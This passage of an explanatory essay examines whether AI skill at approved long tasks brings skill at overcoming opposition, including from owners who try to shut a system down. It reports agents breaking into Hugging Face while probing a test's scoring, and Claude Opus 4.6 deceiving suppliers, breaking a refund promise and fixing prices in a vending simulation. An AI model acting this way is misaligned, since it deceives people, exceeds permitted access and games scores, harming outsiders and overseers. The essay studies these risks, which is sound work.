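A similar argument applies to any sufficiently long task, scientific or not. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, considers work such as large engineering projects, or a long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Longer projects involve more surprises. A system that switched to a new target at each surprise would rarely finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares, also of MIRI, says that a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He calls this the behaviourist sense of the word and makes no claim about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges and went to the pantry for apples, people might talk as though it did.

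Soares sees being good at long tasks and wanting things in this sense as more or less the same. He adds that the outcome a system steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it for. If the two differ, the developers may find out only after building "a generalized obstacle-surmounting engine". He says that when they then try to shut the system down, they will be another obstacle in its way.

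One of his own examples suggests a limit. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays is steering the board towards checkmate against someone who is trying to prevent it. But an ordinary chess program does nothing if the opponent tips the board over or unplugs the computer, because it can only respond to moves in the game. The purchasing system might likewise be able to work around late deliveries but be unable to do anything once somebody changes its password.

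Soares can reply that, unlike in a game of chess, anything in the world might interfere with building a power station, so a system that can reliably build one has to be ready for anything. This is a good reply for the longest and most open-ended projects. But the usual problems in building a power station are bad weather, faulty parts and planning disputes, and a system could handle all of these without being able to resist an owner who cancels the project.

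In approved work, an instruction to stop also calls for a different response from other interruptions. A system that does its job well will get the goods some other way if a shipment is late, but will cancel the order if the owners tell it to. After years of working for them, it will have had to follow many changes of plan and, if they supervised it properly, will never have had to overcome one. Soares's argument requires its skill at getting around late shipments to extend to getting around the owners. That may happen in a system that can reason about anything, but long approved tasks do not train for it directly.

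A later reviewer of Soares's essay observed that investors regret that no AI can found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos, while people concerned about safety are relieved, so progress on the investors' problem makes the safety problem worse. The reviewer saw three possible ways out. A system might pursue a long-term goal but care more about acting with integrity. It might pursue goals in a way that never made betrayal attractive to it. Or people might decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals without human involvement. Only the third limits what a system could do. The first two shape its inclinations, and would leave a very capable system that does not turn on its owners.

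### One skill or several that usually go together

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed these questions in an online conversation. Ngo, an AI researcher, suspected that people lump skills together because humans have them all. He pointed out that evolution did very little to make human brains good at science, but rewarded people for gaining power over others. He concluded that it should be much easier for an AI to reach Einstein's level at science than to reach the same level at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but replied that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how good an AI can get at science without also getting good at taking over the world. Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to treat them as one.

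Their most useful exchange was about which tasks are safer than others. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that developers could build a system with superhuman skill at proving theorems in a machine-checkable form without giving it much general ability to pursue goals. Science worried him more because it involves forming hypotheses about the real world and often designing experiments, which requires planning. He placed analyzing data that someone else has collected between the two. Ngo thought the ability to plan one's effects on the world came in degrees, so a system might have only a little of it. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the machinery a system needs to have any of that ability.

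Purchasing involves a similar range of tasks. Checking that a column of figures adds up is close to proving a theorem, while using old invoices to find out why paper has become expensive is more like analysing someone else's data. Placing small trial orders to see which supplier will lower its price is an experiment on people. On either man's view, a record of success with trial orders is better evidence of a general ability to get past opposition than one of success at checking figures.

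Ngo also gave an example of how an agent might learn some skills without others. An agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might become excellent at finding patterns in data, but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nothing in its training had rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky replied that a language model trained to handle roughly 380 units of text at a time had turned out to handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, but said that a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

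Five years later, memory seems a poor choice of skill to assume systems will lack, because customers want agents that can work for longer and developers have trained them to do so. Systems are more likely to keep lacking a skill if no approved task requires it. Keeping secrets from their owners fits that description better than memory does, though a system might still learn to do it indirectly.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some evidence about how such component skills are related. It proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and compares agents' scores on small artificial tests of these abilities with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems. Scores on one simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 would be a perfect match, and three other tests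 had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results fit the idea that a general ability to adapt helps a system complete long tasks, but they would also fit if newer models were simply better at everything. In either case, the results don't show whether a system could overcome opposition, because nothing in a software repair problem tries to stop the repair.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how to test the underlying theory. Ngo asked for successful predictions that it had made in advance, since elegant theories often look better supported by past evidence than they are. Yudkowsky gave an everyday example: if a new regulation blocks the way somebody makes money, the theory predicts that they will look for another way that gets around it. Ngo agreed that fitting past data is important evidence for a theory, but said the question was whether Yudkowsky had derived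 his predictions from it correctly. People do respond this way to rules that block a profit, but the theory predicts only that they will look for a way around the rule, and businesses that look do not always find one.

### Jobs that come with an opponent

Some approved work consists largely of overcoming resistance. A company may pay security testers to try to break into its own computers while its staff try to keep them out. Litigants, traders and negotiators all face people who would prefer them to fail. These goals count as approved because the people affected permit the contests, even though they try not to lose them. Developers deliberately train systems for such work to overcome opposition, since a security tester that gave up at the first obstacle would be no use to the client. The ability to overcome opposition therefore doesn't have to carry over from training on other kinds of obstacles.

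How much of that skill would help against the owners depends on the job.

- Security testing is probably the closest match, since the defences that a tester learns to get through are the kind that would protect the reserve. But a tester works with the client's consent, within limits that the client has set, and can usually fail many times without anyone switching it off.
- Negotiation teaches a system to conceal its limits and to use pressure, for example by threatening to take its business elsewhere. The supplier can't read the system's messages, though, and the owners can.
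- Litigation teaches persuasion and a good deal about how courts freeze accounts. It takes place in front of a judge who makes both sides follow the rules, and whoever wins relies on the court to enforce the result.
- Trading rewards a system for predicting what rivals will do and for hiding its own plans from them. The rivals want to make money at its expense, which is different from wanting to shut it down.

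So approved work can involve concealment and coercion against outsiders. The purchasing system needs a mild form of both to bargain well. That doesn't show it could use them on its supervisors, who can see and change far more than a supplier can.

A company may also learn little about how well a system can overcome resistance by considering only the job it bought the system for. Developers often sell one general model for many kinds of work. The model that pays the company's invoices may have had extensive training in finding security flaws, because other customers wanted that skill. In that case, the company would greatly underestimate the model's experience with resistance if it looked only at months of routine bookkeeping, and it would do better to ask what else the developer trained the model to do.

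### A year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses, built several of these kinds of resistance into a simulation. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Its score is the money it has at the end. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers overcharge or try to cheat it, and others deliver late or go out of business. In a competitive version called *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run machines at the same location, and each is scored on its own balance.

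In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished the solo version of the benchmark with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the best earlier model. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It misled suppliers about how loyal a customer it was and promised a refund that it then chose not to pay. In the competitive version, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

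Making a profit was an approved goal, but the customers would have tried to stop some of these methods had they known about them. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary commercial task can lead an agent to deceive people without being specifically asked to. It is weaker evidence that the agent could defeat opposition, because the customers could complain but not sue, and no owner or regulator stepped in when it broke its word. The scores also don't show how much of the extra money came from deceit, since an agent that buys cheaply and keeps its machine full will do well too.

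An OpenAI cybersecurity test provides evidence from outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. They appear to have treated an outside company's defences as one more obstacle to a good score, and they were skilled enough to get past them.

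## Do harmful skills rise with general skills in today's systems?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had both general skill and a harmful one, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often the two go together. Researchers therefore score many models on tests of both. If the models that score highest on general skill also know the most about weapons or attacks on computers, harmful skills have so far risen with general ones.

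### Ranking models twice

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Safetywashing* while checking their suspicion that many supposed safety tests really measure general ability. If so, a developer could pass off an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. For this, they needed a general score for each model.

Ren and colleagues began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of such things as common sense, medicine and mathematics. They rescaled the scores so that all 12 tests had the same average and spread. Then they computed the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, and used it as the general score. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so this sum works much like an overall average.

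Next they ranked the models by general score and by score on each safety test, then computed the correlation between the general ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 0 means that models with a higher general rank tend to rank neither higher nor lower on the safety test.

One of the safety tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone do serious harm. Ren and colleagues gave models a lower safety score for right answers, so their published correlations are negative. With the sign reversed, hazardous knowledge correlated with the general score at 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for computer security. Hazardous biology knowledge correlated even more strongly with the amount of computation used in training, at 0.911.

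A little arithmetic shows how strong these correlations are. If every pair of *p* tests correlates at *r*, the first principal component accounts for a share of

(1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*

of all the variation in scores. The 12 ordinary tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, which gives a share of 70%, very close to the 70.8% that Ren and colleagues report. The square root of that share, about 0.84, is roughly how well a typical ordinary test correlates with the general score. The hazardous tests fall on either side of it. A model's knowledge of dangerous biology therefore depended on its general level about as much as its mathematics did.

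The models dated from 2024 or earlier, many were small, and they were answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so it would have been the same even if all 26 models had known too little to help anyone.

By contrast, the general score correlated negatively (between −0.28 and −0.43) with resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick.

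A year later, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared 18 newer models on 12 general tests and a range of dangerous tasks. Safety scores for attacks on computers and for persuasion gradually declined in newly released models. This agrees with the earlier result, but some of the laboratory's tests measure both skill and willingness. On its hazardous biology test, for example, a model could get a lower safety score because it knows more or because it refuses less often. In July 2025 the laboratory also judged that no model had reached even its early-warning level for attacks on computers, but newer models have made that judgement obsolete.

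### One number for most skills

A general score is meaningful only if ordinary skills rise and fall together. Psychologists have long observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the tests share a *general factor*. Several recent analyses have found one in AI models too.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examines 156 models on 10 tests and attributes 75% of the variation to a single factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79.4% for a set of leading models. The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which uses only five tests and 19 models.

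Principal component analysis tends to exaggerate such shares. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the method treats all variation as shared among the tests, including measurement error and variation specific to one test. But the analysis of 156 models used a method that excludes test-specific variation and still found a dominant factor, so the general pattern is probably real, even if the exact percentages are too high.

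There are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some correlations there rest on as few as five models, so this one could easily be due to chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, but also describes an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics.

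This second pattern matters more for harmful skills than its size suggests. Attacking a computer system requires a lot of programming skill, while persuading a bank clerk to release a held payment requires almost none. If a model programs much better than its general score implies, that score may also greatly understate its ability to break into computers.

### Better accountants and better guards

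A correlation between skills across models does not by itself show that one skill helps another. The developers with the most money and computing power improve their models at everything at once, so a model's skills could rise together even if none of them helped any other. Similarly, large companies tend to have better accountants and better security guards than small ones because they can pay more for both, not because studying accountancy makes a person better at guarding doors.

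The correlation with training computation is consistent with both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. A model that trains for longer on more text might develop better general methods, as Yudkowsky would expect, or it might only absorb more facts about every subject, including dangerous chemistry, as Hanson would expect. Either process would produce the rankings that Ren and colleagues found.

To observe transfer, a researcher has to change one thing in one model. She could take two copies of the same model, train one only on honest bookkeeping, and then test both at devising accounting fraud. If the trained copy did better, its bookkeeping skill would have transferred. Repeating the experiment with other kinds of approved work would show which skills transfer and how much.

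A company choosing among models already on sale may not need to know why harmful and general skills rise together. If better models have so far had more dangerous knowledge, it should expect the next upgrade to have more too. The cause matters when developers change how they train. If skills rise together only because developers work on all of them, a developer could leave one out, and the correlation would no longer hold for its model.

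### What phone agents do at risky moments

Knowing about something dangerous doesn't make an AI able to do it, and an AI that is able may still choose not to. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate ability from choice in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a study of phone agents, which are AI systems that operate a smartphone by reading the screen and tapping on it.

Researchers collected 700 moments from real phone sessions in which the next action could do harm. In one, a user has asked for a song, and the screen shows an offer for a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscription button. An agent can also do something irrelevant, such as opening an unrelated page, which doesn't harm the user but doesn't show good judgement either.

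The table gives the results for eight agents on the 684 moments that Tang and colleagues could score automatically. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | General score on ordinary phone tasks | Took any relevant action | Took the unsafe action | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 72.4 | 10.4 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 73.4 | 14.2 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 65.8 | 7.9 | 88.0 |
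| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 61.8 | 24.6 | 60.3 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 37.9 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 52.0 | 41.5 | 20.2 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 66.7 |

The general score correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action, and at only 0.239 with choosing safely once an agent did act. The first measure reflects whether an agent can understand the screen and find the right control, which it needs to do whether it presses "pay" or "cancel". That ability is one component of the capacity for harm, but the 0.906 figure is not a correlation with that capacity as a whole, because a relevant action can be safe or unsafe. An agent that declined every payment would get full marks on this measure.

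Better evidence comes from an experiment on 200 of the moments. When Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots, the share of moments in which the agents did nothing relevant rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, and safe ones from about 52% to 19%. Differences between developers can't explain this, because the same agents were tested with and without screenshots. The experiment shows that the agents relied on the same ability, seeing the screen, for both safe and unsafe actions, though it is unsurprising that they work badly without it.

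The correlation of 0.239 between general score and safe choice is fragile because it depends on one agent, AutoGLM. AutoGLM was by far the weakest of the eight and took a relevant action in fewer than 200 moments, but it usually chose safely when it did. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.71 and lowers the other correlation to about 0.79. Among the remaining seven agents, those with higher general scores therefore tended to choose more safely, but there were exceptions. Claude chose safely nearly three times as often as MobileAgent despite having almost the same general score, although Tang and colleagues marked Claude's ordinary tasks by a looser rule.

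In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested models' choices rather than their skill. They gave models two simulated tools that would do the same job, one of them harmful, and warned them about the harm. General capability had little to do with which tool a model chose, but the harmful tool's name could affect the choice. OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools 15.8% of the time when their names made clear what they did, and 59.3% of the time when the names sounded harmless.

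An owner who has seen only harmless behaviour from a system needs to know whether it来 from safe choices or from incompetence. AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of moments but took the safe one in only 19.0%, so most of its harmlessness came from incompetence. If the purchasing system has never made an improper payment because it can't navigate the bank's menus, the next upgrade may enable it to make one.

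### Where did Mythos Preview's security skills come from?

The most important recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, attributes this restriction largely to the model's skill at finding flaws in software and writing *exploits*, programs that use those flaws to make the software do something its owners did not intend.

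*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, which had already been improving fast in this field. Its tests included simulated attacks on networks that nobody was defending.

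Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, the model fits Plato's point that someone good at guarding is also good at stealing, because Anthropic made it better at exploiting flaws by making it a better programmer.

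Yet in March, Anthropic had described the previous model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anyone who tested that model could reasonably have concluded that the two skills were separate, but within weeks they would have been wrong about its successor.

Steady general progress could produce such a sudden change. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will succeed in about 3% of attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed in about 35%. As skill at each step grew gradually, a test that counts only finished exploits would show almost nothing for years and then a sharp rise.

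Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on attacking software. Exploits are very good practice problems for automatic training because there is plenty of public software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising it. Carlini and colleagues chose to look for a type of flaw that tools can confirm reliably. Concentrated practice would also be likely to produce a sharp rise in one skill.

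The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the model was trained on closely related skills. Anthropic describes the training only in general terms, as a mixture of public text, public and private datasets and material written by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". That could include a lot of practice at repairing insecure code. Such practice would be approved work, but it would also teach the model much of what an attacker needs to know, even if nobody intended that.

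An independently checked list of the tasks used in the later stages of training would show whether direct training took place, but not how much difference it made. To measure that, Anthropic could train two copies from the same starting point and leave every security task out of one. This would be very expensive for a model of this size, and an experiment with smaller models might miss skills that appear only in large ones. A cheaper option is to test the copies that developers save during training. If skill at exploits rose in step with ordinary programming skill, that would support Anthropic's account, but if it jumped when security tasks were added, direct training would be the better explanation.

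*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen security tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

These figures measure the size of the jump but don't identify its cause. If Anthropic's account is right, the model's general abilities should have jumped roughly as far as its security skills. Anthropic reports that the model's overall gains were above its earlier trend, which supports that account somewhat. A proper test would measure both gains on the same scale. If the model were seven months ahead in everything, its security skills would need no special explanation. A lead only in security would suggest that someone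 had trained the model for it.

Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at security tasks, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. The model therefore seems to have gained a good part of its skill between the two versions. This slightly favours direct training as the explanation, because developers usually do task-specific training late, but late training also includes a lot of ordinary programming.

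Finding flaws and exploiting them did not improve together. In records from 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million worth of use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws with any tool. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the clear advance was in exploiting them. So the skill most useful for repairs came before the one most useful for attacks. Both accounts can explain that order, since an exploit requires more steps and developers may also have started training for it later.

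The public evidence doesn't show which account is true. Only Anthropic has given a first-hand account, and it would have reasons not to say so if it had trained a model to attack. If Anthropic's account is true, developers who want excellent programmers should expect capable attackers too, at least until someone finds a way to prevent it. If Anthropic did train for attacks, other developers could choose not to.

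Even on Anthropic's account, the approved and harmful skills were similar. Repairing a program and attacking it both require reading code closely and working out what it will do. This is much stronger evidence that an AI good at programming could break into computers than that an AI good at bookkeeping could deceive a judge.

### A laboratory where knowledge was not enough

High scores on tests of hazardous skills do not always lead to real-world results. In biology, leading models have outperformed experts on tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to such models helps beginners do laboratory work themselves.

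The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

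Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. The group with AI had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

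Too few people finished for the trial to reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore ran an additional, unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is compatible with a small disadvantage or a considerable benefit, but probably rules out a tripling.

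Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Experts write the tests and phrase the questions precisely, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models also made mistakes, particularly in a task where they had to recommend specific materials. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with AI never sent a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

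The trial ended in August 2025, and its models are now more than a year old. GPT-5 was available only for the last part. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, and more experienced users might have got better results from the same models. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, so a beginner without such help would face more difficulties.

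The trial measured what people could do with an AI system's advice, not what a system can do by itself. Mythos Preview could run the program it was examining, see what went wrong and try again without a person's help. The models in the laboratory had to rely on a beginner to describe what had happened and carry out the next step. A purchasing system is closer to Mythos Preview's situation as long as it is dealing with ledgers, emails and online payments. If keeping the reserve required someone to go to a bank with identity papers, the system would have to rely on another person to apply its knowledge of banking, much as the models relied on beginners to apply their knowledge of biology.

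## Can useful competence be built without the harmful kind?

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks, which no biologist can do by inspection. The best Go programs play better than any professional, although people have found odd strategies that beat some of them. Neither kind of program can write an email, and more training on proteins or Go would not teach it to. AlphaFold is valuable, and its owners can switch it off whenever they like. Taken literally, the claim that every useful system is strong enough to be harmful is therefore false. It is less clear how much of the work people want from AI such programs could do.

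### One job at a time

Proteins and Go suit a narrow program for similar reasons. The question always comes in the same form, developers can check the answer, and the program has plenty to practise on, either decades of laboratory measurements or millions of games against itself. Parts of the purchasing system's work are nearly as self-contained. A narrow program could forecast how much paper the company will use, read the amounts off invoices or flag unusual payments. Bargaining with a supplier and keeping the shelves full after that supplier goes bankrupt are less self-contained. In bargaining, for example, the supplier may write anything, and nobody has a list of correct replies.

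A narrow program can still be dangerous within its domain. A program that predicts which candidate drugs are poisonous, so that chemists can discard them, would work just as well for someone who wanted a poison. But the program could not obtain the ingredients or hide from the police.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could be generally useful without anyone building a general agent. He proposed a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Some would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover almost any job. In the company's case, one service would forecast demand, another would compare quotes and a third would draft the order. The forecasting service would finish once it had produced its numbers, and would not need the company's reserve.

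The usual reply is that combining the services recreates the general agent. Someone or something has to decide which service to call when the supplier goes bankrupt. If a clerk decides, the company still needs the clerk and works at the clerk's speed. If a planning service decides, and can call on all the others, the combination can do most of what a general agent could. Anyone who gave the planner a different goal would then redirect the whole collection.

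Drexler anticipated this objection and denied that a system of services is equivalent to a single agent with a single goal. A planning service can propose several plans for people to choose from, and separately trained services can look for faults in them. This is a good answer about control, since the owners can step in at several points, but it is weaker on what the system is able to do. If the owners stop choosing between plans because the first one is nearly always fine, the system can do whatever its planner and its permissions allow.

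The proposal has also become harder to apply as the market has changed. A company that buys forecasting, comparison and drafting services today may get the same language model with different instructions for each. Instructions and permissions then separate the services, but the skill behind each one is general.

### Leaving out minds

An older idea was to build a broadly capable system but withhold one kind of knowledge it would need to do harm. On Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky described a "behaviorist genie", using "genie" to mean an AI that carries out orders. This one would understand materials and machines very well, but its designers would stop it from modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved, simple models allowed. It would find it hard to deceive or manipulate its programmers because it couldn't work out what they would believe.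 Yudkowsky thought it might still achieve something important enough to change the world's situation, though he called the restriction very severe.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more effort into AI designs that do without models of people, while also working on designs that use them. One of their reasons was that people can check an AI's work more reliably if it has no such model. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and the planners who inspect the design like it. If the AI has no model of people, their approval is good evidence that the network is sound. If it has one, the design may partly reflect what planners tend to approve of, so their approval is weaker evidence.

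Their example also shows the difficulty, as they acknowledged, because a transport network has to take people where they want to go when they want to travel.

The two proposals would give up somewhat different work. Yudkowsky's genie could design a battery or a bridge, but it would be poor at teaching, selling, managing staff or arguing a case in court. The purchasing system could still forecast stock, but it could no longer bargain, which is largely a matter of guessing what a supplier will accept, and it would struggle with vague requests from a director. Avoiding human models altogether would also exclude tasks where success means people like the result, such as planning a city or writing a novel, unless somebody could state the requirements without mentioning what people want.

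In return, the owners would get some protection, because a system that can't predict its opponents would be at a serious disadvantage. The protection would be incomplete, since a system that understood machines well enough might get its way without persuading or deceiving anybody.

Neither proposal fits language models. Developers train these models to predict text that people wrote, which involves a lot of guessing about what the writer knows and wants. Models learn to do this from novels, court reports and complaints about late deliveries alike. A developer who removed every document that shows how people think would have very little left to train on. Researchers have therefore tried more recently to withhold much smaller bodies of knowledge.

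### A library with some books missing

The simplest method is to keep the unwanted knowledge out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a four-stage procedure to do this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numerical settings so that anyone can download and alter them.

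1. They used an existing language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About nine in ten contained too few of them to need further attention and went straight into the training set.
3. A small language model read the rest and estimated how likely each was to be hazardous. It had learned from about 198,000 labelled examples, including ordinary biology, so that it could tell a textbook chapter from a worrying one. Documents above a threshold were out.
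4. They trained new models from scratch on what remained, and one on the unfiltered text for comparison.

The models had 6.9 billion adjustable settings, which is small by current standards, and each was trained on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which skipped the third stage and discarded every document the word search had caught, between 8% and 9% of the total. Training on filtered text repeated a small part of it, so that all the models trained for equally long. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

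To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the same test that Ren and colleagues had compared with general ability. This test could have misled them, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together, and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

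The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. Ren and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge rises with general ability across models, but in this case O'Brien and colleagues deliberately separated the two. However, they stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original hazardous questions right, and their models were weaker than other open models of the same size. They also warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

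They then tried to train the knowledge back into the filtered models. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo most safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Circuit breaking, one of those earlier safeguards, trains a finished model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing. It stopped working even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

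O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a large number, since anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect the cost of good training text to be the greater barrier. The documents and questions they borrowed cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, which they thought might make the models' ignorance last even longer. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors in them and added the results to the training text. This didn't help much, and the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that even wrong documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

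### The same questions with the book open

Filtering controls what a model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues also tested how filtered models perform when given the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of biology papers, choosing ones that a layperson would find hard without the summary and trivial with it. When given the summaries, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

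So the filter had removed the facts but left the ability to use them. Circuit breaking did the reverse to some extent, because it stopped models from answering even when they were given the passage. The two methods together gave better protection than either alone, but no combination tested withstood both further training and supplied text.

A company that runs its model on its own computers could make use of this weakness. It could withhold hazardous facts from the model itself and keep them in a separate database that it opens only to users it trusts. A vaccine laboratory could then get help that a stranger could not, and the company could change who has access without retraining the model.

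### Knowledge in a removable part

How well a filter works depends on how accurately it labels documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Loosening the filter would keep more useful text but also let more dangerous text through. They therefore trained models on all the data and tried to confine the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model.

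One method reserves a small part of the network for unwanted knowledge before training begins. When the model reads a document labelled as unwanted, training adjusts only the reserved part. When it reads one that is clearly acceptable, the method switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Documents of uncertain status train the whole network as usual. After training, the method sets the reserved part to zero, which deletes whatever that part has learned.

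Mistakes in labelling do less harm with this method because, once the reserved part of the network is good at a subject, an unlabelled document on that subject tends to adjust that part more than the rest. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This leakage into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

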